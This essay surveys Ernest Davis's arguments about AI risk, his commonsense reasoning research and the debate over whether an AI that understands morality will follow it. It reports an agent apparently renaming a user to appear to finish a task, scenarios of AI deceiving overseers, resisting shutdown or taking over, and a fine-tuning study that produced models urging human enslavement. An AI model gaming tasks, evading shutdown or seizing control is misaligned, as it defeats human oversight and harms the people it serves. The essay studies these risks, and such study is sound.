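# Ernest Davis on AI safety: common sense and engineered safeguards

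## What Davis said in 2019 and how he ranks the risks from AI

Ernest Davis is a professor of computer science at New York University. He has spent most of his career trying to get computers to do commonsense reasoning, which means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, time, people and their purposes that nearly all humans reach without training. He studied mathematics at MIT, earned a doctorate at Yale and joined NYU in 1983. He published *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge* in 1990. In 2019 he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Rebooting AI*, about how to build AI that people can trust.

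Davis is also sceptical about the danger of superintelligence, meaning a machine with far greater intellectual abilities than humans in nearly every field. He gave his reasons in a book review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), and in a telephone interview on 9 August 2019 with Robert Long of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group published the transcript as *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019).

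The interview was part of a series in which AI Impacts sought to collect the arguments of people who were relatively optimistic about AI risk. *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* (2020) described the aim as exploring reasons to expect that advanced AI will be "safe by default", meaning safe without a special effort to make it so. Long (2019), in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, wrote that AI Impacts approached Davis because of his expertise in AI and his critical review. The other interviewees were Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, reported that all five seemed to expect AI to advance without a sudden jump, and that several trusted people to fix problems as they arose. They disagreed about whether to start safety work early. Gleave saw value in laying the foundations of the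 field ahead of time, while Hanson had heard few good reasons to do so, and Davis was closer to Hanson.

Davis was arguing mainly against Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence*, which Davis reviewed in 2014. In Davis's summary, an AI that reaches human level will probably go far beyond it within a few years, perhaps within hours or minutes, and may then take control of human society. The AI need not be malicious. If set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, it might seize the resources of the earth and then of the galaxy to build more computing power. If told to make exactly one million paperclips, it would make them and then exhaust the universe checking its count. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued similarly for about two decades. The Argument's *If someone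 builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the thesis of his 2025 book with Nate Soares as the claim that life on Earth will end if companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything. Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook (Davis wrote 47 exercises for its third edition), has a milder version of the worry and proposes machines that stay unsure of what humans want. All three see the main difficulty as alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

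Long began by asking the question behind the series, whether it is valuable to put significant effort now into reducing the risk from advanced AI. Davis replied that such work was "very low priority" compared with the nearer risks from computer technology in general. He thought both the fears and the proposed remedies were misdirected. He argued that intelligence does not bring unlimited power, and accused his opponents of believing that "if you're smart enough you get to be God". He also argued that any machine with something like human intelligence will need common sense, and that designers can give a machine that has it moral rules to keep it from doing "spectacularly foolish and evil things". He said they can also build the machine so that it cannot block its own off switch.

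Davis directed this criticism at the picture of the future presented by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and to a lesser extent by Russell. When Long asked about the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, Davis said he had not followed their work closely and did not want to criticise it specifically. He did not doubt that much of it was good.

### The estimates

Long asked how likely it was that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without significant additional effort. Davis doubted that the question was well defined, since without more work on AI there would be no advanced AI to worry about. So he restated it to assume that the safety institutes close, nobody worries about regulation, and those in power do whatever they want. In that case, he saw a "sufficiently significant probability" of a serious threat, but attributed almost all of it to misuse, meaning people using AI for bad ends.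 He thought the probability that autonomous AI will be "one of our major problems within the next two hundred years" was less than one in a hundred.

That number excludes misuse; Davis called the chance that people will cause serious harm with AI, "to some extent or other", fairly large. It also covers cases where AI becomes one of our major problems without threatening existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so his probability for a catastrophe of that kind must be lower still. His opponents are much more pessimistic. Bostrom gave no probability, but Davis judged from the tone of the book that it was at least one half. Yudkowsky later went further. In a post of April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom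 Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

Davis told Long that he would be surprised if AI reached human levels "across the board" within fifty years, that is, before 2069. He thought AI still lacked common sense, meaning and a good theory of learning, and he expected these to take decades of work even after the field changed direction. He had already concluded in *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that superhuman general intelligence was not imminent, because computers lagged so far in vision and language.

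Davis's one-in-a-hundred estimate rests mostly on his confidence that people can make AI of human level or above safe, and less on his long timeline. Long's question separated the odds that such AI arrives from the odds that it then causes trouble. Davis answered with the fifty years and gave no number for the remaining hundred and fifty. Suppose that only AI of human level or above could become a major problem by itself, and call the chance that it arrives within two centuries *p* and the chance that it then becomes a major problem *q*. Davis's estimate requires *p* × *q* to be below 0.01. If *p* is 50%, *q* must be below 2%; if *p* is 90%, *q* must be close to 1%. The timeline could account for the estimate alone only if *p* were under 1%, and Davis does not seem to believe that, since he speaks of decades of further work.

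This matters because Davis's timeline has held up worse than anything else he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building AI systems, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". That falls short of "across the board", but only seven of his fifty years have passed. If Davis is wrong about the date, his estimate of the risk depends entirely on his arguments about safety.

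### What he would worry about first

Davis did not recite a ranked list, and his superlatives do not quite fit together. Early in the interview the insecurity of the "internet of things", the everyday devices now connected to networks, was far more urgent than superintelligence and one of his "bugaboos". Later, when the talk had turned to law, the most urgent question was fake news. From his remarks one can assemble roughly this order:

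| Risk | How Davis described it | Remedy he had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime, cyberterrorism, insecure devices | "an awful lot more urgent" than work on superintelligence | Practical security |
| Bots that spread fake news | "the most urgent question" | Law, if it can avoid infringing free speech |
| Autonomous weapons | "a pretty urgent problem" | Political action |
| Misuse of AI in general | "a very serious danger" | Politics |
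| AI that does the wrong thing through incompetent design | "a very large" problem | Good engineering, with safety features built in |
| AI that becomes a major threat by itself | Probability "very small" | Moral rules and an off switch |

Davis looked to the people who build the machines to deal with bad design and AI that becomes a threat by itself, and to law and politics for most of the other risks. Asked whether making powerful AI safe would take substantial research and money, he said he would put the effort into thinking about law and regulation, which he added was not easy. He had no answer to the fake-news problem, for instance, because he could not see how to stop the bots without restricting speech. His example of a security problem was an adversary who takes control of every car connected to the internet and uses them as weapons. He said this had little to do with the AI safety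 projects then under way.

There are two kinds of machine that Davis would not build at all. The first is a robot that can reproduce itself cheaply. He compared it to the rabbits that settlers brought to Australia, because a thing that copies itself and has no predators will multiply until it becomes a nuisance. This danger does not depend on superintelligence, which might even lessen it, since a clever device is harder to build than a crude one that copies itself quickly. The second is any machine that people have reason to suspect is conscious. The owners of a conscious machine must ask whether they may turn it off and what they owe it, and Davis wanted programs to remain tools that people can use as they choose. Though he did not draw this out, moral qualms about turning a machine off would also weaken the off switch, which he relies on as a safeguard.

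On both points he called himself more conservative than many people in AI safety, who in his view assume that such robots will exist and try to design them safely. In 2014 he had been more conservative still, writing in the review that he had "no objection" to restrictions that would "halt AI research far short of human intelligence". His model was the Asilomar guidelines, under which biologists in the 1970s limited their own experiments with recombinant DNA. Amodei, who fears the technology far more, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks instead for a slowdown, with legislation that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself. The stricter position was easier for Davis to take because he expected his restrictions to affect no actual research in the foreseeable future, whereas Amodei's would bind companies now, including his own.

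Events in 2026 support much of what Davis said about misuse. On 8 October OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators had used ChatGPT. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that the Iranians invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names. This is recognisably the problem Davis described, though he spoke of bots and these campaigns relied heavily on people. Much of what the sham centre published seems to have been honest research by local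 staff who, on the available evidence, did not know whom they were working for.

The political action Davis wanted on autonomous weapons had begun before he spoke. Governments have been discussing these weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014.

Neither case shows whether Davis ranked the risks correctly, because propaganda and weapons could be as urgent as he said and autonomous AI could still be more dangerous than he thought.

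### What would change his mind, and what he has written since

Long asked what concrete evidence would move him, and Davis named three things:

- **Startling progress on understanding.** His timeline would then change, "and that makes the problem harder". As examples he offered a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it, and a system that got every answer right on a set of science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers.
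- **AI systems with a bent of their own.** It might turn out that certain types of system inherently tend toward the single-minded pursuit of malevolence or of "their own purposes". Davis called this an empirical question, and the prospect "wildly unlikely, but it's not unimaginable".
- **People who develop such things uncontrollably.** The amount of sheer malice among hackers amazed him, especially in those who do it for mischief and gain nothing.

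Progress on understanding shortens the time available, but his remedies would still apply. Uncontrolled development is a form of the misuse he already feared. Systems that drift toward purposes of their own would weaken his position much more, because his low estimate of the risk depends on machines following the rules people give them.

Davis does not appear to have revised his 2019 estimate in print. His CV lists a January 2024 talk called "The Short Term Risks of Artificial Intelligence", a title that fits the priorities he gave Long, and a 2025 article with Marcus on AI's continuing lack of common sense. He reviewed Nate Silver's *On the Edge* in December 2024 and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, in October 2025, both for *SIAM News*, a magazine for mathematicians.

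Marcus has responded publicly to the strongest version of the opposing case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, a short post pointing to his review of Yudkowsky and Soares in *The Times Literary Supplement*, he contrasted the physicist Max Tegmark's praise ("the most important book of the decade") with a comparison to Scientology in *The New York Times*, and wrote that the truth was "somewhere in between". His advice was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." In 2019 Davis described his own opinions and Marcus's, in their book's chapter on trust, as "pretty much convergent", but Marcus spoke only for himself in the post.

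## Common sense as a research problem in Davis's work with Gary Marcus

Davis's confidence that people can make AI safe depends on a view of what a capable machine has to know, a subject he and Marcus have worked on together for more than a decade. When Marcus returned to AI after a long break, he sought Davis out because he thought Davis's 1990 textbook dealt with the field's central problem. Davis and Marcus tell this story in their essay *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, from about the end of 2024.

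In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Davis and Marcus introduced common sense mainly by example, asking whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you could make a salad from a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. In *AI's hardest problem?*, they define it as the basic knowledge we expect ordinary people to have, such as that people dislike losing money and that a wallet can hold it. Davis defined common sense more exactly in a 2023 survey of commonsense tests, using ten criteria that Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023) list in *Dialectical language model evaluation*. Among other things, common sense supports reasoning, does not depend on any one task or sense, concerns generalities rather than individuals, and does not come from books or school. It is therefore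 common sense that someone in Paris is not also in Rome, but not that Paris is the capital of France.

Translation shows why a program might need commonsense knowledge. In June 2015 Google Translate correctly used different German verbs for "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working", because each noun often appeared near the right verb in its texts. When Davis and Marcus put a few words between the noun and the verb, it chose the wrong verb in both cases. It described the electrician who came to fix the telephone as functioning properly, and the telephone on the desk as labouring. Robots can make worse mistakes, such as a robot waiter pouring a guest's wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom.

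By 2015 researchers had good theories of a few areas of common sense, such as the order of events in time and the sorting of things into categories. Davis and Marcus gave several reasons why the rest was so hard. Scenes that seem simple can have an intricate structure. When Tom Hagen has a horse's head put in Jack Woltz's bed in *The Godfather*, the viewer must understand that Hagen foresaw that Woltz would realize the head was meant to make him realize how easily Hagen could have him killed. Most of the facts a machine will need also come up very rarely, a problem they called the long tail. Few texts, for example, mention cockroaches in wine glasses. It is also unclear how general a rule should be. The rule that a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole might also cover nails in wood, but a hole made by a pin in water fills at once. Finally, a little common sense is not much use, so companies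 have little reason to pay for the early stages of the work.

Collecting facts automatically had not solved the problem. NELL, a program that had been gathering facts from the web since 2010, had 9,047 entries under "amphibian" and none under "poem". Davis and Marcus doubted that any "silver bullet" existed and wanted researchers to combine the existing approaches.

In *Rebooting AI*, Davis and Marcus propose a research programme to build machines "equipped with common sense, cognitive models, and powerful tools for reasoning". They argue that these would lead to deep understanding, which machines must have before they can "reliably anticipate and evaluate the consequences of their own actions". Davis thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, was not aimed at such understanding. He told AI Impacts in an interview that it was unlikely to solve the main problems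 "without a major turnaround", by which he meant that the field would have to engage with meaning and commonsense knowledge.

### Reasoning about containers

Davis's work on containers gives an idea of the research he wanted. *Reasoning from Radically Incomplete Information* (Davis, Marcus and Chen, 2013) starts from how little people need to know to reason about them. Wendy finds a beetle inside a cup, covers the cup with her hand, carries it outside and dumps the beetle on the lawn. A reader can follow this without knowing the exact shape of the cup. Even a reader who thinks a beetle is a kind of worm can tell that it stayed in the cup on the way outside.

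The paper sets out rules that justify such conclusions. Three of them, in words:

- Two different objects never overlap in space.
- An object moves continuously, so it cannot vanish from one place and turn up in another.
- A rigid object that is a closed container at one time is always a closed container.

The full theory is in formal logic, so that a program can check every step of an argument. The first rule looks like this:

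∀ p,q:Object; t:Time  p ≠ q ⇒ DR(Place(t,p), Place(t,q))

Here Place(t,p) is the region that object p fills at time t, and DR means that two regions do not overlap.

Suppose a marble is inside a sealed, rigid box at noon, and the box stays closed until one o'clock. The marble could only get out through the walls. Because it moves continuously, it would have to overlap with a wall at some moment. Two objects never overlap, so the marble is still inside at one o'clock.

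The argument holds whatever the marble's size or material, and whether or not someone is shaking the box. It also works for an eel in a closed fish tank. It works in reverse too, so if the marble was in the sealed box at noon and is outside at one, the box was not rigid. Physics simulators, such as those in video games, are poor at this kind of reasoning. In *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, the fuller 2017 version of the theory, Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue give the example of a closed can half full of sand. To conclude that the sand stays in when someone shakes the can, a simulator needs the shape and position of every grain and has to trace every collision.

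This generality takes a great deal of labour. The 2017 theory has 72 axioms and 78 definitions, and the proof that someone can put a small object into an open container takes 300 steps. In 2013 the team's theorem-proving software could not find even the proof about the closed box until they split it into four pieces. Davis and colleagues put the work on the 2017 theory at about three person-months and guessed that 200,000 axioms would take 250 person-years (their rate implies about 330). They wrote that it was "anybody's guess" how much of common sense those axioms would cover. *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (Zeng and Davis, 2022) presents a working program, but for a toy world in which containers can be loaded, sealed, carried and dumped. The method gets its inferences exactly right but has never come near the scale a household robot would need.

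### The Winograd schemas

Davis also helped create the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best-known test of common sense in machines. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The program gets one of the two sentences at random. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word leads to the same answer for both sentences, so a program that relies on it will be right half the time.

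Davis wrote most of the original collection himself in the summer of 2010, at a steady three schemas an hour. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell what happened next. The systems that succeeded used language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. These are the scores on the standard set of 273 sentences, except where the table gives another:

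| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entries in a competition, on 60 similar pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | A purpose-built language model | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on thousands of similar sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% |
| For comparison | People, on 143 of the sentences | 92.1% |

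Kocijan and colleagues accept that models have beaten the test but deny that those models have common sense. They point out that simple word association gives the answer away in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and something needs repairing, and people repair roofs more often than trees. The sentences also leave out most of everyday life, with only one about what people know of each other's beliefs and none about ethics. They also note that models that picked the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for it, and that scores fell sharply when other researchers corrected for loose scoring, flaws in the sentences and leakage from the training data.

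Their most interesting reason is an admission that the test's creators were wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to, as people do. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in an email in February 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. So the denial is more than an excuse made up after losing, though it was others who had seen the problem in advance.

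A test from 2023 supports them. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo gave the trophy sentence to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. With "too small", the model answered that "it" referred to the trophy. With "too big", it chose the case and then called the sentence contradictory. They reported this model in most detail because it made the most mistakes, but the sentence was already all over the web, and a system that understood it should have answered correctly. However, Kocijan and colleagues point out that the evidence that scores fall after corrections comes from models trained specially for the task. GPT-3 had no such training and still reached 88.3%.

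Other tests also had faults. According to Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, Davis found in his 2023 survey that most commonsense benchmarks contain a good deal of mere common knowledge and that many require obscure encyclopaedic facts. They also tend to be multiple choice. Of 48 tasks labelled "common sense" in one large collection, only one let the system answer in its own words. Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any set of short questions could test common sense adequately. They suggested having a system read a long document and give free-form answers to questions, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions.

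### How today's models do on the tests Davis chose

That is close to one of the two signs of progress Davis had named to Long, answering questions about a story or a film. The other was answering science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) suggested questions at the level of a ten-year-old about time, causes, the human body, and situations that are impossible or pointless. For older students, Davis wanted questions that connect textbook science with what one sees in a laboratory. In the journal version, Davis (2016) argued that standardized exams are unsuitable because exam writers make them hard for people and so miss much of what is hard for computers. By that reasoning, the high marks that language models get in such exams do not count as this sign of progress. The trouble with his alternative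 is that it has no fixed endpoint, since a question no longer qualifies once a model can answer it.

People now routinely give language models whole books and ask them about the plot, and leading models take video as well. The field reached this point without the turnaround Davis wanted, as companies stayed with deep learning and made the networks much larger. He was wrong that this direction was unlikely to succeed, at least by a test he chose himself.

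One large comparison with people seems to point the other way. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) took 4,407 statements and asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with them and whether most others would. A model's score combines how often it sided with the majority and how often it predicted the majority correctly. The best model scored higher than 64.5% of the people, but 25 of the 35 scored below the human median. Most of the models were old by 2025, though the set included GPT-5. A bigger problem is that the score measures agreement with other people. For example, 12 of 21 people accepted the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so a model that rejects it loses points, even though Davis would be unlikely to count a proverb as common sense.

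Davis and Marcus now rest their case on reliability. In their essay, they describe experiments in which an OpenAI model put an astronaut on the far side of the moon with the earth in view, and confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. They wrote that developers can fix any one such error, but new ones keep turning up. That was a fair description of the models of 2024. But no finite number of successes could answer this complaint, and people keep making mistakes too.

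Davis and Marcus made one testable prediction, that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not work well until there was major progress in common sense. They thought this might require "wholesale revisions in how AI is approached". The evidence at the time supported them. In a simulated company with 175 office tasks, the best agent completed 24%. By late 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Either agents acquired a good deal of common sense without the revisions, or the work needed less of it than Davis and Marcus thought. The prediction may hold longer for a kitchen robot, which can't retry after a mistake with the wine the way a software agent can run its code and see whether it works.

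Progress in mathematics does not count against Davis's view in the same way. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) noted that the Google DeepMind system had succeeded on thirteen mathematical problems, compared with four for its predecessor. He and his co-authors on the Winograd paper had already observed that AI has much more trouble with concrete things than with abstractions, so success in mathematics is roughly what one would expect on their view.

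### What this means for safety

The Winograd result creates a difficulty for Davis that he does not seem to have addressed. He expected a machine with human-level intelligence to have common sense, and so to recognize that turning the world into paperclips is pointless. But he and his colleagues concluded from the schemas that a machine can do what people do without the knowledge people use to do it. If today's models have common sense, he was wrong about what deep learning could achieve. If they lack it, machines can become very capable without it, and he cannot count on them to have it by the time they are able to do harm. He could reply that these models still do not match humans across the board, and that closing the gap will require common sense. Even if that is true, common sense would offer no protection from the machines built before then.

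Davis saw a different connection between the two fields, telling Long that "work on AI is an aspect of work on AI safety". This is convincing for the dangers he ranked high. A cleaning robot that sweeps up the cat does harm because it lacks the knowledge of what a cat is, and giving it that knowledge makes it safer.

Yet Davis also says that startling progress on understanding would make the safety problem harder. The two remarks are consistent, because the same research can prevent accidents caused by ignorant machines and bring powerful machines sooner. Whether this tradeoff is good depends on which danger is greater. Davis considers the accidents the greater danger, so by his ranking it plainly is. Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who worry more about powerful machines, would reject it.

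How a machine gets its common sense also matters. In the theory of containers, every belief is a sentence that someone can read and correct, and a designer could plausibly add a moral rule to the list. Language models acquired whatever common sense they have from text, and nobody can yet check that common sense line by line.

One failure in the simulated company shows how hard it can be to tell what a machine is missing. An agent had to ask a particular colleague a question on the office chat system but could not find that person, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Davis and Marcus took this as a failure to grasp the difference between the real world and the world of software. They may be right, but the agent may instead have taken the easiest way to appear to finish the job. In that case, a better understanding of offices and colleagues would only have helped it find a less obvious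 trick.

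## Whether a machine that understands morality will follow it

Davis expects better understanding to make machines behave better. His argument, as he gave it to AI Impacts in 2019, comes to this:

1. A machine with intelligence comparable to a human's must have common sense.
2. Common sense includes moral understanding, which means being able to predict what people will judge right or wrong.
3. Designers can readily give such a machine moral motivation, which means a disposition to act on those judgments.
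4. So the machine will not turn the world into paperclips, or commit mass murder to fetch the milk (an example of Russell's).

Most of the dispute is about whether an AI that understands morality will be motivated to follow it, and Davis wrote little about this. In his 2014 review, he wrote that if an AI understands human morality, it is "hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in making it comply.

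Common sense can prevent disasters caused by misunderstanding an order. A robot told to fetch milk might kill to get it because it took the order to mean "no matter what". If it has common sense and is trying to do what its owner meant, it will know that the owner would rather go without. But a robot could understand its owner perfectly and, through some fault in its training, have getting the milk as its only goal. Turning the world into paperclips is, as Davis said, pointless for the people who ordered them, but a machine with no other goal would still have a reason to do it. Designers therefore have to supply the motivation separately, and Davis thought they could do so by building in moral rules.

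Bostrom imagined an AI seizing the galaxy to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, but this is little evidence for or against his scenario, because he had in mind a far more powerful machine whose only goal was the proof.

Davis called an understanding of present-day ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI", and he has turned out to be right. Bostrom had made the programmer's task look almost hopeless by writing that the definition of a moral term must end in the AI's programming language and finally in the addresses of memory registers. Davis replied that people in the 1960s had argued in much the same way that machines could never be intelligent. Bostrom also compared the problem to computer vision, apparently without noticing that his own scenario assumed somebody would solve vision. Language models have since learned to discuss moral questions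 competently from text, without anyone defining fairness in terms of registers.

Davis also argued that a dangerous AI would need to understand morality. Bostrom credits superintelligence with "social manipulation superpowers", and Davis pointed out that an AI that seems completely amoral will be bad at manipulating people. But this example counts against him, because successful swindlers understand morality very well and are not moved by it.

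### The rule of the admirable dead

Davis suggested that designers build in a rule. They would choose a set of admirable dead people, whose biographies the AI will have read on the web, and instruct it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people must be dead because Bostrom would predict that the AI will manipulate the preferences of living people.

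Davis saw three advantages in this. People get some of their own moral sense the same way, the rule is easy to explain, and it is "comparatively solidly grounded", so it is unlikely to have a counterintuitive fixed point. A fixed point is a set of values that an AI settles on after repeatedly revising its own, and the fear is that its designers would find those values monstrous. What Gandhi disapproved of is a matter of history, so an AI cannot change it by reflecting.

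Davis meant the rule as a minimum standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving people, and did not want it to govern everyday decisions. He granted that nobody could use it until AI had a very powerful understanding, but said the same was true of all of Bostrom's solutions.

Suppose the designers choose Abraham Lincoln, Florence Nightingale and Gandhi as the people whose serious disapproval a machine must avoid. A household robot goes for the milk and finds a child blocking the refrigerator. All three would have seriously disapproved of hurting the child, as the robot can tell from any biography of them, so it waits. The rule just as clearly forbids turning the whole earth into paperclips, because that would kill everyone.

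The AI has more trouble with situations the three never encountered. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of microscopic robots, or nanobots, that distribute morphine to prevent suffering among wild animals. In 1928 Gandhi agreed to have a dying calf killed to end its pain, which suggests some sympathy with the aim, but drugging every deer in India might well have appalled him. The AI has to work out what he would have thought if somebody had explained nanobots and ecology to him, and the answer may depend on how they were explained. Because the AI composes that explanation, it regains some of the ability to manipulate the answer that Davis hoped to remove by choosing dead people.

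The rule also permits anything that the three would not clearly have condemned, so the AI may act when their view is uncertain. Davis could have the AI ask a living person in such cases. He could also reply that he only wanted to prevent extermination and slavery, though drugging all the world's wildlife would also be a drastic step.

The forum poster was fairly friendly to the proposal and thought that, under this rule, an AI built to answer questions would stop once its answers gave its operators too much power. The poster added that the people need not be dead, since designers could instead specify what a living person would have disapproved of in 2015. Bostrom himself had wanted to tie an AI's values to an object at a particular time, so he and Davis were closer on this point than the review suggests. The poster's main worry was that an AI might find it harder to work out the views of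 the dead than to take over the economy, in which case it would become dangerous before the safeguard worked.

Bostrom hopes that a well-designed superintelligence could find a better morality than the present one. Davis considers this unnecessary and very dangerous. Such a machine might decide that humans are vermin, as the King of Brobdingnag does in *Gulliver's Travels*, and that it should replace them with a worthier species. Davis thinks people would be entitled to stop it even if it were right according to some ultimate theory of ethics. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that "decides to consider the question for itself".

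The year 1700 is an odd choice for someone who wants to rule out slavery. John Locke, one of the most admired people of the time, had invested in the Royal African Company, which traded in slaves. A panel of his contemporaries might not have "mostly seriously disapproved" of enslavement, so the designers would have to pick people whose views match their own. Davis would probably accept that, since his aim is to keep the AI close to ordinary human morality. His comparison still has some force, because people in 1700, whose morality was terrible in many ways, did not advocate exterminating humanity.

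One critic of the review objected that philosophers had failed to solve ethics in 2,000 years. Davis answered that nobody needs the ultimate solution, because a machine only has to understand enough to avoid the worst acts. This is a good answer to the objection about understanding, but it leaves open whether the machine will act on that understanding.

### Understanding without adopting

Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pressed this point in February 2015 in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He wrote that an AI could come to understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. Davis had not quite denied this. He had said that it would be easy to make the AI follow morality, not that it would do so by itself.

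Bensinger's argument about feedback is a stronger objection. Researchers can easily see whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but progress in ethics is harder to observe because people disagree about the answers. A machine that gets ethics wrong can also remain just as powerful. If a robot bumps into furniture because it cannot see, its makers will notice the fault and fix it, but a robot that does not care about people may work very well for years.

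He also argued that proposals like Davis's face a dilemma, using the example of an AI that is supposed to do what Gandhi would want. If programmers build in this goal before the AI is clever, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves and may well get them wrong. If they wait until the AI is clever enough to work out the definitions for them, they need a way to know whether its answer is honest.

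Davis does not appear to have answered any of this. In 2019, when Long brought up another part of Bensinger's reply, about whether a modern person could gain power in the ancient world, Davis said he had missed or forgotten it.

Rohin Shah, who wrote much of the Alignment Newsletter and was also one of the AI Impacts interviewees, listed the Davis interview in issue 63 that year as a critique of alignment, without a summary or an opinion. In the comments, one reader criticized Davis for treating common sense as all or nothing. The reader argued that "fire is hot" and "killing is bad" are both common sense, but a machine could easily have one without the other.

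The reader then tried to improve the argument by suggesting that if a single method can learn the rest of common sense, it might learn morality too. But an AI may have one part that models the world and another that scores possible actions, and a method that works very well for the first may work badly for the second. Another reader was highly confident that future AIs would know what people regard as common-sense morality, because that knowledge helps with any goal that involves dealing with people. This reader was less confident that anyone would get the AIs to adopt it. Even humans, who probably have an innate drive to follow social norms, sometimes break them.

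### Barnett's challenge

Language models gave Davis's side a better argument than he had made himself. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's leading figures should think alignment is easier than they once did, given how well OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and keep within moral limits. He cautioned that he was not claiming MIRI had expected AIs to fail to understand human values.

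Barnett's claim was narrower. MIRI had long stressed how complex human values are, and he took this to mean that its researchers expected it to be very hard to build a system that could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as a person can. GPT-4 could nearly do this, and it gave its judgments in plain writing that designers could use.

This weakens Bensinger's dilemma, because a program with a good idea of what Gandhi would have condemned appeared while AI was still too weak to do much harm by lying about it. It also answers the concern about timing in the forum post, since moral understanding came well before any ability to take over the economy.

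Barnett's critics replied that moral knowledge is no use until something connects it to the machine's motivation. They doubted that a model's moral judgments would hold up in situations far from its training. They also argued that if a much stronger AI searched for options the model judged acceptable, it would tend to find ones the model had misjudged. This last objection also applies to using the opinions of the admirable dead as a standard, if the AI's guesses about those opinions contain errors that a determined planner could exploit.

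Barnett also argued that language models act on their users' intentions as well as understanding them, let people shut them down, and show no sign of seeking power. One critic answered that Bostrom had expected this of weak systems. *Superintelligence* describes a pattern in which "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A weak AI may be pretending to behave well, or it may be sincere, like Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by pleasing the sponsor in the ordinary way, but later it becomes clever enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

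Barnett saw no evidence that present models were pretending and asked only that people move their estimates somewhat, which seems fair. If Bostrom's theory and Davis's both predict that weak models will behave well, good behaviour does little to show which theory is right. But many people had expected trouble early on, and they should revise their views. The critic conceded that it was probably good news that AI had acquired general knowledge before it became good at pursuing long-term goals, but said the models of the time were barely agents. Barnett predicted that within a few years they would be much more capable agents and still about as willing to accept correction.

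### What trained models have done

The models of 2026 are capable agents, so there is now some evidence about whether a machine that understands morality will be motivated to follow it. A model first learns from a great deal of text, including what people think about right and wrong. Developers then try to get it to act on that understanding, mainly by training it further to behave the way they want.

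Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that a little more training can undo a model's good behavior. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to behave well, and trained it on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. On eight selected questions about other topics, about 20% of the new model's answers were misaligned. For instance, it asserted that AIs should enslave humans, or gave the user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. A control model, trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, gave almost none.

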